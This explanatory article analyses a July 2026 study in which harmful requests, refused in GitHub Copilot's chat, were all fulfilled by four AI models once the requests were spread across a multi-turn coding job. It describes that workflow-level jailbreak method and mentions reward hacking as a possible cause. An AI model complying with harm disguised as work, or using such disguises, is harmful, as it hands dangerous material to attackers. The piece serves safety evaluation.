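# How researchers got AI models past their safeguards by disguising harmful requests as work tasks (July 2026)

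## What happened in July 2026?

Abhishek Kumar and Carsten Maple of the Alan Turing Institute in London posted *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 4 July 2026 and revised it on 9 July. The paper concerns GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant with millions of users. Kumar and Maple put 204 harmful requests to each of four AI models in Copilot, and found that the models answered 8 of the 816 in the chat box but all 816 when the same requests came up inside a longer programming job. They call this a workflow-level jailbreak, in which the user spreads the harmful purpose over the ordinary stages of a software job and no single message contains all of it.

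The Register, a technology news site, reported the finding, and other outlets picked it up. The Hacker News summarised most of the finding in its headline, *GitHub Copilot Refuses Harmful Requests in Chat, Then Writes Them in Code* (2026). The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot’s safety by hiding harm in a workflow* described two of the redacted examples that The Register had seen, a question about fooling a breathalyser and a guide to smuggling bulk cash out of the United States.

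Some of the coverage went further than the paper. The it-daily headline *GitHub Copilot Generates Blocked Malicious Code* fits only part of the material. Of the 204 requests, 126 came from two general collections of harmful requests, and a guide to smuggling cash, for example, is not malicious code even if it is in a code file. The Next Web wrote that nothing about the method is specific to Copilot. That may well be right, but Kumar and Maple tested no other tool, and they list three other coding assistants, Cursor, Cline and Windsurf, as future work.

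### Refusals, filters and account checks

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Its developers then train it on sample conversations with good answers, including some that decline harmful requests. In the next step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score well.

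Some developers also use written rules in training. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, gives two examples. One is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts against a list of principles. The other is Deliberative Alignment, which OpenAI uses to teach a model to reason through a safety policy before it answers.

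The result is a learned tendency to refuse, stored in the same numerical weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of Python, rather than a list of banned topics that the model looks up. *Beyond the Single Turn* counts a reply as a refusal if it declines outright or steers the conversation to a different topic. Kumar and Maple did not count an attack as successful if the reply offered a safe alternative, a general discussion or only a warning.

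A filter is software separate from the model, so a company can add or change one without retraining the model. GitHub's *Application card*, the company's public description of Copilot Chat, defines content filtering as a system that scans prompts and responses and blocks harmful content before the user sees it. A filter can catch a harmful answer that the model should have refused to write, but only if the answer reaches the filter in a form it can detect.

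It is unclear whether Copilot's filters were running during the study. In its list of supported models, GitHub states that prompts and outputs for all the default models go through filters for harmful, offensive or off-topic content. In the card, however, it writes only that Copilot Chat "may include" such a system "at times", and describes what the filter does "when enabled". Kumar and Maple left every setting at its default, so most likely some filtering was on and the material got past it. That would be surprising, because a question about breathalysers is off topic for a programming assistant. But the researchers could not see inside the hosted service. They concluded only that defences that check just the visible chat turn may miss harmful text written into a file, while it-daily reported as fact that conventional filters fail to detect it.

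Account checks are different again because they concern the customer. A company can look at who holds an account and what that person has asked for over days or weeks, and can suspend the account if the pattern looks bad. This doesn't require the model to detect anything at the time of the request, but someone does have to keep records.

### Jailbreaks and coding agents

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user typically has no special access. In the Turing Institute study, the attacker had an ordinary developer's access, changed no settings and supplied none of the harmful answers, which the models wrote themselves. In a jailbreak the user is the adversary, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants instructions in a web page or file that the model later reads. According to Kumar and Maple, most earlier jailbreak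 research used single messages or conversations.

A coding agent gives such a user more opportunity than a chatbot, whose only output is its reply to a message. GitHub says that in Copilot's agent mode, the model plans a task with several steps, edits files, runs terminal commands and revises its work based on the results. Much of what the model produces therefore goes into files and never appears as a chat reply. The user's messages can be short and uninformative ("run it again"), because their meaning depends on the project and on what happened earlier in the session.

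The same models produced both results, so the study did not compare a chatbot with a separate coding tool. Kumar and Maple always used Copilot with the same settings inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and varied the structure of the interaction.

### One product, several companies

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes Copilot, but the language model behind it (the backend model) often comes from another company. The four backend models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. GitHub also lets organisations connect models from other suppliers, including OpenAI and xAI. It says some actions in agent mode may still go to Copilot's built-in models, so one programming job can involve more than one model.

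When a developer types a message, Copilot combines it with context such as open files, project details and the earlier conversation. It sends all of this to the backend model, then formats the response. The model's maker trained it to refuse certain requests, but GitHub controls what Copilot sends to the model and how it filters prompts and outputs. When the model is Claude, for example, prompts and outputs still pass through Copilot's own filters, according to GitHub's page on where its models run.

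GitHub seems to be mostly responsible for checking accounts. In a 2025 version of its documentation, GitHub described an agreement under which Anthropic retains no data from Copilot, and said that Google Cloud, which hosts some of the models, does not log GitHub's prompts to monitor for abuse. Terms like these protect the privacy of customers' code, but presumably also leave the model makers with few records to review if a Copilot user spends a week extracting harmful material. GitHub would be in a position to notice, but its public card on Copilot Chat does not describe how it checks accounts.

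GitHub tests for jailbreaks and insecure code, as well as violence, self-harm, hate and sexual content. Its staff write adversarial prompts, and AI-assisted graders score the responses against the company's standards. GitHub does not specify whether any of these tests run over a whole agent session or only over single exchanges, the distinction that matters for a workflow-level jailbreak.

No reply from GitHub, Microsoft, Anthropic or Google appears in the paper or in the coverage by The Next Web, it-daily and SC Media, whose *AI coding assistants bypass safety filters through workflow manipulation* summarizes The Register's report. These sources also don't indicate whether any of the four companies has changed its safeguards in response. Kumar and Maple write that they disclosed their findings to the affected providers of models and coding agents, but they give no date and mention no answer.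 it-daily repeats their account. The Next Web says the researchers contacted Anthropic, Google and GitHub for comment, which may be a loose description of the same disclosure, since asking for comment is normally a reporter's job. Outsiders who report a similar flaw to GitHub might not be paid, because its bug bounty excludes Copilot chats that are off topic and unrelated to programming.

### What a safety benchmark counts

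The contrast Kumar and Maple found is awkward for the companies partly because of how the field measures safety. Researchers send a model a benchmark, which is a fixed, published set of test requests, and mark each response. They then report either the percentage of requests the model refuses (the refusal rate) or the percentage of harmful requests it fulfils (the attack success rate).

The July study drew on three such sets. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which surveys 56 benchmarks, quotes HarmBench's makers as saying they chose behaviours that break laws or norms and that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry out. AdvBench has 520 requests. Hammurabi's Code has 509, all about harmful software engineering.

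Most benchmarks of this kind send one message and judge one reply. *Beyond the Single Turn* criticizes this approach for mental-health conversations, where a single message can leave out most of what matters. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a paper on voice commands in cars, makes a similar criticism about agents. It says that the usual benchmarks focus on whether a model should answer or refuse, and that text-only refusal tests do not fully capture the risks once a model is choosing tools and actions.

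One good reason for testing single replies is that they are quick to mark. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) explains that jailbreak benchmarks have typically relied on keywords, meaning that a program searches each reply for stock refusal phrases. This method can catch "I'm sorry, but I can't help", but it works badly on a folder of files that an agent has been editing for an hour. Standard tests also make results easier to compare, as *RAS* (2026) notes, because every model gets the same message. In a long session, each model's work changes what a sensible user would type next. Kumar and Maple avoided that problem by following a fixed script, but then had two experts judge all 816 answers by hand, which is slow.

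A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on refusal rate, so some researchers also test for over-refusal, using harmless requests that look dangerous. On these tests, a lower refusal rate is better.

The most detailed review for programming is *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), which covers thirteen public sets of requests for malicious code, including AdvBench. Young and Moody distinguish whether a model refuses to write malicious software when asked from whether the code it writes for an innocent user contains exploitable bugs. Writing on "code security" often confuses the two. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and only tests of refusal are relevant to the July study.

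Young and Moody are sceptical of comparisons even within that group. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 requests and define malicious code differently, and none of the thirteen came with a standard statistic for agreement between independent raters on what counted as a refusal. A model's measured refusal rate therefore depends heavily on which set was used. As of early May 2026, ten of the thirteen used only single messages. One, MOCHA, split requests over several turns, and two, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, judged an agent's whole course of action on a task.

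## What did the researchers test, and what did they find?

Kumar and Maple took harmful requests from existing benchmarks and gave each one to the same models in four ways. Three were short, simpler ways of making the request, used for comparison. The fourth was a programming job that ran over several exchanges. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the answers should come from how they presented the request.

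### The product and the four models

Kumar and Maple ran the tests from 2 April to 22 June 2026, using the default settings of Copilot Chat 0.30.3, the Visual Studio Code panel where developers type requests to Copilot. They tested a more capable model from each of Anthropic and Google (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a faster, cheaper one from each (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They didn't add models by OpenAI, Meta and others because of limited budget and access, and the work of marking answers.

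These were all versions that the public could use. GitHub (2026) had added Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Copilot for subscribers in February. GitHub's early June announcement, *Gemini models in Copilot CLI, cloud agent, and the Copilot app* (2026), still labelled Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview, but even student subscribers could use it. Gemini 3.5 Flash became available on 19 May, midway through the study, so all the tests on it must have taken place in the last five weeks.

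Kumar and Maple give the editor's version as 1.103.0. Visual Studio Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) dates that release to 7 August 2025, almost eight months before the tests began. But when GitHub (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash, it said the model required version 1.115.0 or later. Either the researchers used a newer editor for some of the tests than the one they reported, or GitHub did not enforce its minimum. I don't expect this to change the counts much.

 

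It matters more to anyone who wants to repeat the study, because editor updates can change the instructions that Copilot sends with a user's message. One update to version 1.103, for example, changed the prompts for an OpenAI model.

Copilot has since added models that Kumar and Maple did not test. Claude Sonnet 5 became available eight days after testing ended (GitHub, 2026), and by early September Copilot also offered Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (GitHub, 2026).

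### Where the 204 requests came from

The largest group, 78 requests, came from Hammurabi's Code, a set of 509 requests described in *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote the set by hand, mostly at Delft University of Technology, because earlier tests of harmfulness dealt mainly with ordinary language, not software. It has 155 requests about malware, 165 about copyright, and 189 about other unfair or dangerous uses, such as phishing, biased code and attacks on AI models. The researchers discarded vague requests and those that could just as easily serve a good purpose.

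The topics range in seriousness from trademarks and open-source licence terms to ransomware. Kumar and Maple's 78 requests span 24 of the 26 subcategories, so they must include most of the copyright topics, and a "harmful request" in this study can involve a software licence violation as well as a tool for extortion.

Another 75 requests came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 510 behaviours. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide for writing the behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests and 100 ask for copyrighted material. Another 100 come with background text, such as a profile of a person to target, and 110 come with an image.

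HarmBench sorts its behaviours into seven subjects: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. Kumar and Maple write that their sample covers "all six". They may have miscounted, or they may have left out copyright, which HarmBench handles with a separate program that checks whether an answer reproduces protected text.

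The remaining 51 requests came from AdvBench, the oldest of the sets. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it with 500 harmful instructions on themes such as threats, discrimination, misinformation, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. A version with 520 is now in use. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) classifies only 130 of those as requests for code and the other 390 as requests for knowledge. Most AdvBench requests would therefore be out of place in a software project, and one might expect a model to detect them there.

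Some of this knowledge is easy to find. In a small check, one of HarmBench's makers searched Google and found the information needed for half of 20 randomly chosen AdvBench behaviours, but for none of 20 HarmBench behaviours that come with background text. A model that fulfils a request from these sets has failed to refuse, but how much that helps a criminal depends on the request.

Kumar and Maple used samples because they wanted people to mark the answers. Hammurabi's Code and HarmBench together contain 1,019 requests, so four models would have produced more than 4,000 answers in the programming job alone. The researchers sampled across the categories of both sets so that a few types of harm would not dominate. This gave them 204 requests (78 + 75 + 51). They tested each request on four models, making 816 request-model pairs, and ran each pair under all four conditions, for a total of 3,264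 results.

### Three short ways of asking, and a long one

In the direct chat condition, the researchers submitted the benchmark's request unchanged in Copilot's chat box. This is the conventional test, and it shows how the models respond when the request isn't disguised.

In another baseline, the model had to read the request from a data file and answer it. Coding agents read files constantly, and a model might be less careful with text in a file than with text a user types. If that alone explained the July result, the models would have complied here too.

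For the last baseline, the researchers asked the model to edit some code in a single step, adding a harmful request and its answer. As in the programming job, the answer would go in a file rather than a chat reply. This baseline tested whether making a request look like coding was enough to get past the models' safeguards.

In the full programming job, the harmful test questions were part of a software project, and the model wrote the answers into the project's files. The person using the model, whom Kumar and Maple call the operator, supplied the questions and the rest of the project but no part of any answer. If the operator had pasted in harmful text for the model to edit, the study would have shown only that the model will edit such text.

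Kumar and Maple did not release the harmful answers, the exact prompts or full transcripts, and they redacted harmful terms in their figures. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot grade the answers themselves.

### What counted as a success

Kumar and Maple counted an answer as successful only if it was specific, gave the user something to act on, and satisfied the request. Partial answers did not count, but usable instructions would have counted even with a warning attached.

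The benchmark makers define success more leniently than Kumar and Maple. Mazeika and colleagues count a success when the model clearly tries to fulfill the request, even if its code is wrong, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* also accepts any reasonable attempt. Kumar and Maple's stricter rule makes a perfect score in the programming job harder to reach. It also lowers the baseline scores, since a partial answer in chat counts as a failure. They describe the baselines as near-complete refusal, though, so partial answers were probably rare.

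They marked by hand because automatic graders, including language models used as judges, can be unreliable on replies that mix refusal, warnings and partial help. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' experience gives some idea of the gap. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Pairs of human labellers scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on a sample of 1,000 replies, using a version of kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight. The automatic classifier that Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose averaged 0.82 against the human labels. A jump from 1% to 100% would still be clear despite errors at that rate, but the errors could easily outnumber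 the eight successes in a baseline.

For the programming job, Kumar and Maple first checked all 816 answers and judged every one harmful. The two experts then labelled the same answers independently, with the models' names replaced by letters, and both marked them all as successful. In the baselines, clear refusals counted as failures, and only the other replies needed checking against the rule.

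The paper gives no kappa for the two experts because it is undefined. Both experts put every item in the same class, so pₒ and pₑ both equal 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Their raw agreement was 100%, but because the items included no failures, this is little evidence of how the two would have rated borderline answers.

### The counts

| Condition | Question it addressed | Requests fulfilled | Attack success rate |
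|---|---|---|---|
| Direct chat | Do the models refuse the plain request? | 8 of 816 | 1.0% |
| Request read from a file | Is moving the request into a file enough? | 8 of 816 | 1.0% |
| Single code edit | Is presenting it as coding enough? | 8 of 816 | 1.0% |
| All three baselines | | 24 of 2,448 | 1.0% |
| Full programming job | Does a longer job change the outcome? | 816 of 816 | 100% |

Neither putting the request in a file nor presenting it as a code edit changed the count. In some of the code-edit refusals, the model replied that it could not modify the code to generate harmful responses, so the models recognised the request in its new setting at least some of the time.

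Out of 204 requests in each of the three baselines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fulfilled one each, Gemini 3.5 Flash two and Gemini 3.1 Pro four. The same few requests probably got through each time. If so, the combined total of 24 is really eight pairs of model and request counted three times, and the 2,448 results contain less evidence than 2,448 independent results would. Google's models account for six of the eight, but the difference between four successes and one is too small to rank the models.

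All eight came from the 312 Hammurabi's Code pairs (2.6%), with none from the 300 HarmBench pairs or the 204 AdvBench pairs. Kumar and Maple consider this consistent with earlier evidence that harmful requests about software sometimes get past refusal training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had tested the full Hammurabi's Code set on 70 models and found that they answered requests about watermarking, remote-access tools and attacks on AI models close to half the time. They suggest that models answered the requests about remote-access tools because such software has many legitimate uses, including technical support. The difference between the benchmarks may also exist because AdvBench and HarmBench have been public for longer, so developers have had more time to train their models on similar requests.

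The 70 models were older, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out expensive ones, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those from July 2026. Still, 2.6% is low for a set that had given the earlier models so much trouble, and the four models in Copilot looked safe on this conventional test.

In the full programming job, 808 pairs went from failure to success, and the other eight succeeded again. The differences between models and between benchmarks disappeared. A company that had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.6 over Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused slightly more in chat would have gained no protection in this test. The models also fulfilled the general requests from AdvBench, which had nothing to do with programming, as fully as the ones about malware.

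When the operator followed the script, the first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges with the agent, or more if the code needed debugging. Kumar and Maple did not try to minimize this number, so an attacker might need fewer exchanges.

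## How much does the result prove?

Kumar and Maple showed that disguising harmful requests as work tasks can get four widely used models past their safeguards in Copilot, and works far more often than asking outright. Their evidence is weaker for a success rate of exactly 100% and for their explanation of the cause. They did not measure how much the answers would help a criminal.

### What 816 out of 816 can mean

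A perfect score in a limited number of trials doesn't prove that a method always works. Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases called the rule of three. If something never happens in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety evidence, explains how the rule is used for side effects that no patient had during a trial.

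If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the July study, the jailbreak never failed in 816 trials of the programming job, so the failure rate would be at most 3/816, or 0.37%, and the success rate at least 99.6%.

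That calculation assumes the trials were independent, but they weren't. Kumar and Maple used one script throughout, put the same 204 requests to all four models, and usually handled the requests in small batches. After a model answers one batch, its answers are part of the text it reads before the next, so it will probably answer that one too.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics to this problem:

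effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of trials in a cluster, such as a batch, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. If ρ is 0, all the trials count. If ρ is 1, each cluster counts as a single trial. The lower bound for the July study depends heavily on what one treats as a cluster:

| What counts as one independent trial | Number of trials | 95% lower bound on success |
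|---|---|---|
| Each request on each model | 816 | 99.6% |
| Each request, if all four models always behave alike | 204 | 98.5% |
| Each batch, if a batch holds ten requests | about 82 | 96.4% |
| Each model | 4 | 47% |

These bounds come from the exact formula, because the shortcut breaks down for very small numbers. The batch size of ten is only an example, since Kumar and Maple don't give theirs. The last row is the extreme case, with one session per model for the whole programming job. That is what they describe, read literally, when they say they started a fresh session for each "model-condition run". But 47% is too pessimistic, because a model could have refused a particularly nasty request partway through a session, and none did.

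We can't tell from the July data which row is closest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the uncertainty of clustered results, based on how far individual scores in a cluster are from the average. When every score is the same, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, however strongly the trials depend on one another.

Kumar and Maple made only one attempt per request and model in the programming job, so repeated runs would help. By comparison, in *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in five coding tools and ran 86,496 trials, or four for each task in every combination they tried.

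Even then, the rate would apply only to this script. Kaur argues that when an attacker adapts each message to the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial. The July script was fixed, so the argument doesn't fully apply, but the researchers still tested only one disguise. They don't describe how they developed it, and they are unlikely to have chosen one that failed in early attempts. The average disguise might therefore have a success rate much lower than 100%, though an attacker would also choose one that works.

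None of this weakens the contrast with chat. Even if there were really only four independent trials, the chance of all four succeeding would be one in 100 million if the programming job succeeded only 1% of the time, as in the baselines.

The comparison is also fairer than many in this field, because Kumar and Maple used the same requests, models and definition of success on both sides. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often draw conclusions from attack success rates that are not comparable. Comparing Kumar and Maple's 100% with a rate from another paper that used different requests and a different definition of success would be much riskier.

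### Whether the labels are right

Every answer the two experts labelled came from the programming job, and Kumar and Maple had already judged all of them harmful. An expert who sees one harmful answer after another may start to expect the next one to be harmful too, and the study had no way to detect this.

Cohen's kappa is undefined here because both experts gave every answer the same label. If one expert had marked a single answer as a failure, the two would have agreed on 815 of 816 answers. The agreement expected by chance would also have been 815/816, so kappa would have been 0, the score for raters who do no better than chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that two raters may put most cases in one class because they correctly recognise them, but kappa counts that agreement as chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*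 recommends a different statistic, AC1, when more than about 60% of cases belong to one class.

AC1 for the July labels would be a perfect 1, but that wouldn't show whether the experts could tell a bad answer from a good one, because they saw no bad answers.

Kumar and Maple could have tested this by mixing in, say, 200 answers that should fail, including harmless text from ordinary projects, partial answers, and confident answers with nothing usable in them. If the experts had rejected all 200, the rule of three would put their false positive rate below 1.5%. If the experts had accepted 40, readers would know that some of the 816 were probably failures too. The baselines had already produced more than 2,400 failures the researchers could have used, but most were refusals, which are easy to spot, so partial answers would have been a better test.

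This check matters because people who label jailbreak results often count an attack as a failure even when the model didn't refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of 330 answers that weren't refusals, produced by GPT-4o mini under eight kinds of attack. Human labellers had counted only 73 of them (22%) as successful.

A higher share is plausible in the July study because the models were stronger and some of the eight attacks scramble or fictionalise the request, which tends to spoil the answer. But 100% under a strict rule is far higher than 22%. Perfect agreement is also unusual. In another set that Mu used, three people labelled 400 answers as failed, partly successful or successful, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

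Kumar and Maple reply that their rule was conservative and that the experts worked independently, but they accept that such judgments can be subjective. They were right not to leave the judging to software. They cite *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared language models' judgments of answers to attacks with human ratings. Many of the models did little better than guessing, and averaging the judgments of several models did not clearly match the human ratings.

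Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Gao took 596 answers that people had already labelled and gave them to a specialised classifier and to three general chat models. Two figures describe each judge. Precision is the share of answers it calls successful that really are, and recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Together they determine how far it miscounts:

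reported successes = real successes × recall / precision

The classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it reported about 17% too many successes. The chat models' recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The worst of them would report only about 7% as many successes as the human labellers.

Mu's results are more encouraging. The best of six automated methods, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human verdict on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, though the people who built JADES also built the first set. A similar judge could have given a third opinion on the July answers with little extra work, which would have been especially useful if some known failures had been mixed in. Kumar and Maple suggest using automatic judges, checked against human labels, in larger future studies.

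Labelling errors could undermine the claim that all the answers in the programming job met the rule, but they wouldn't remove the gap between that job and chat. If only 22% of the July answers had really met the rule, as in Mu's set, there would still be about 180 successes in the programming job against 8 in chat.

### What caused the change

Kumar and Maple conclude that the failure is "caused by the multi-turn IDE workflow" (the editor programmers work in is called an IDE). Their baselines rule out file placement and a single code edit as explanations.

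However, the programming job differed from the baselines in several ways. It had more exchanges, and the model did harmless work before anything harmful came up. The project also gave a reason for producing the material. The operator commented on progress and handed over requests in groups, whereas the paper describes the baselines as one request at a time. Any one of these differences might have been enough to produce the effect, or it might need several together.

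Take just two of them, the number of exchanges and the stated purpose. A full test would have four versions: neither feature, each one alone, and both. Kumar and Maple have results only for something like the first and the last, about 1% and 100%. With all four, one could calculate how much depends on the combination:

combined effect = both − exchanges alone − purpose alone + neither

If each feature alone left success at 1%, the combined effect would be 100 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 99 percentage points, and the paper's explanation would look right. If a long session alone raised success to 100% and the stated purpose alone left it at 1%, the combined effect would be zero, and the stated purpose would make no difference.

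Kumar and Maple discuss an earlier attack, CodeJailbreaker, that disguised a request for malicious code within one message. So not every disguise needs several messages, though this one may.

These comparisons would separate the main possibilities:

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A long session of unrelated programming, then the plain request | Whether length alone weakens refusal |
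| The content of the whole job in one message | Whether spreading it out matters |
| The same job with a different stated purpose | Whether the purpose matters |
| One request per session | Whether earlier answers lead to later ones |
| The same exchanges with the same model outside Copilot | Whether Copilot's own instructions and tools contribute |
| Harmless questions in both chat and the programming job | Whether the chat refusals were about harm |

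The last comparison matters because Copilot's filters are also meant to catch off-topic content. A question about smuggling cash might fail in the chat box partly because it has nothing to do with code. If a harmless question about train timetables also failed there, some of the gap between chat and the programming job would exist because the questions were off-topic, not because they were harmful.

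This can't be the whole explanation, because the requests from Hammurabi's Code were about software and the models still fulfilled very few of them in chat. It could partly explain the results on the other two benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues built a control of this kind into their test. Each risky task has a harmless twin that requires similar work, and an agent gets a safety score on a task only if it can complete the twin. They wanted to avoid crediting an agent with safety when it was merely incompetent. In the July study, similar twins would have shown how often Copilot refused harmless questions.

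Kumar and Maple acknowledge that the cause is also uncertain because the companies can change hidden instructions, filters and models without notice. The paper gives dates for the whole study but not for each condition. If all the chat tests came first, a later change could in principle have made the models more compliant. That seems unlikely, because the change would have had to affect four models from two companies in the same way. Alternating the conditions from day to day would have ruled out this explanation.

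The researchers propose running the same comparison in other coding tools to find out whether the model, the software around it or the two together are responsible. That would not separate the effect of the job's length from the effect of its purpose, which matters for designing a defence. If long sessions make the model less likely to refuse, a company could have it reconsider requests without the earlier history. If the purpose persuades the model, the company would need to train it to be more suspicious of that purpose.

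### How much the answers would help a criminal

An attack success rate weights every request equally, so a breach of a software licence counts as much as ransomware. It also doesn't account for what the person asking could have done without the model.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines the missing quantity as misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate with a weaker, unguarded model

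Both rates are for the same harmful tasks, and a task counts as completed only if the model does it accurately. Kumar and Maple measured something close to the first rate but did not measure the second. If a freely available model with no safeguards could do 90% of the same tasks, the uplift from getting past Copilot's safeguards would be at most 10 percentage points. For the hardest requests, that model might fail almost every time, and the uplift could be large.

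The first rate is also uncertain, because an answer can be specific and look usable but still be wrong. The July rule did not require the experts to run the code or try out the instructions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as maths, where they could check the answers, and then applying eight jailbreaks. All eight got the models to answer the maths questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

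That loss is smaller for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses were still substantial in a preliminary test of agents, and they tended to persist on questions that needed a lot of reasoning. The July answers came from agents, including one running on Haiku 4.5, so some may have been wrong, but it would be rash for a company to count on that.

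The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. They then did laboratory work over eight weeks. Because both groups could search the web, a difference between them would show what the models added to public sources.

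*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller study of work done on a computer, with 10 participants from outside science and engineering and 47 from those fields. Experiments like these are slow even for one topic, and it is hard to see how anyone could ethically run one on extortion.

It is also unclear how closely the benchmark requests resemble what criminals ask for. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of how similar the wording was, the benchmark requests scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real messages. The difference isn't surprising, because most people who use chatbots aren't asking for anything harmful. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

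Kumar and Maple don't claim to have measured uplift. They required answers to be specific and usable because, as they point out, counting every non-refusal would exaggerate the risk. That makes their result more worrying than a count of non-refusals, but it still measures only what the models would write.

### Other tools and newer models

The researchers write that their result establishes the failure in Copilot with these four models and may not carry over to other coding agents, ordinary chat products, direct access to the models, or later versions. A test by Feng and colleagues supports that caution, because the choice of coding tool made a bigger difference to the safety of strong models than of weak ones. The same model could therefore be more or less safe in Cursor than in Copilot.

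As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the July comparison, either on another coding agent or on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The companies may have run their own versions privately.

Anthropic's publications suggest that the result could prove more about some subjects than others. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model released in two forms, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in the Fable version. In its discussion of cyber safeguards, the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, reports that the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also says that Anthropic set the classifiers to block some harmless requests to give a wider safety margin.

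Such classifiers might well have stopped some of the July malware requests. They seem less likely to help with harassment, copyright or smuggled cash. Anthropic describes the results of its standard tests of harmful requests as mixed for the model behind Fable 5.1 compared with that model's predecessor, so there is little reason to assume the weakness has gone away. The system card for Fable 5.2 has a section on agentic safety that includes influence campaigns and prompt injection, according to the table of contents in a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Good results in that section would not answer the question raised in July, because answering it requires giving the same model the same harmful request both in chat and as part of a job.

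Kumar and Maple withheld their prompts. They accept that this limits replication but consider it necessary to prevent misuse, and they recorded software versions and dates to help others as far as they could. Anyone repeating the study still has to write a new script, and if a newer model refuses, it will be hard to tell whether the model has improved or the new script is worse.

It would help to follow Kaur's advice on what she calls positive controls and also run the new script on a model known to have the weakness, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the script still worked on Sonnet 4.6 but failed on Fable 5.2, the tester could attribute the failure to the newer model. If it failed on both, the tester could conclude nothing about either model. Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep test material under controlled access. Kumar and Maple could share their script on similar terms, so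 that another laboratory could run it without publishing it.

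## Why would a model refuse in chat and comply at work?

The four models in the July study were able to refuse, and did so almost every time in the three baselines. An explanation therefore has to cover both why a longer job changed the outcome completely and why putting the request in a file or a single code edit didn't change it at all.

Researchers have proposed several causes, and they can overlap. The model may be trying to finish the job. Its safety training may have covered conversation much better than long programming sessions. It may misjudge what the material is for. Or it may detect the harm and still not refuse.

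### Refusing would leave the job unfinished

In chat, a refusal is a complete reply. Kumar and Maple think the models complied at work because the harmful request was one more item to process, and turning it down looked like a failure to finish the job. They add that the behaviour is consistent with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on some measure without doing what the measure was supposed to check. They didn't test this, and their study has no condition in which the model could finish the job without the harmful material.

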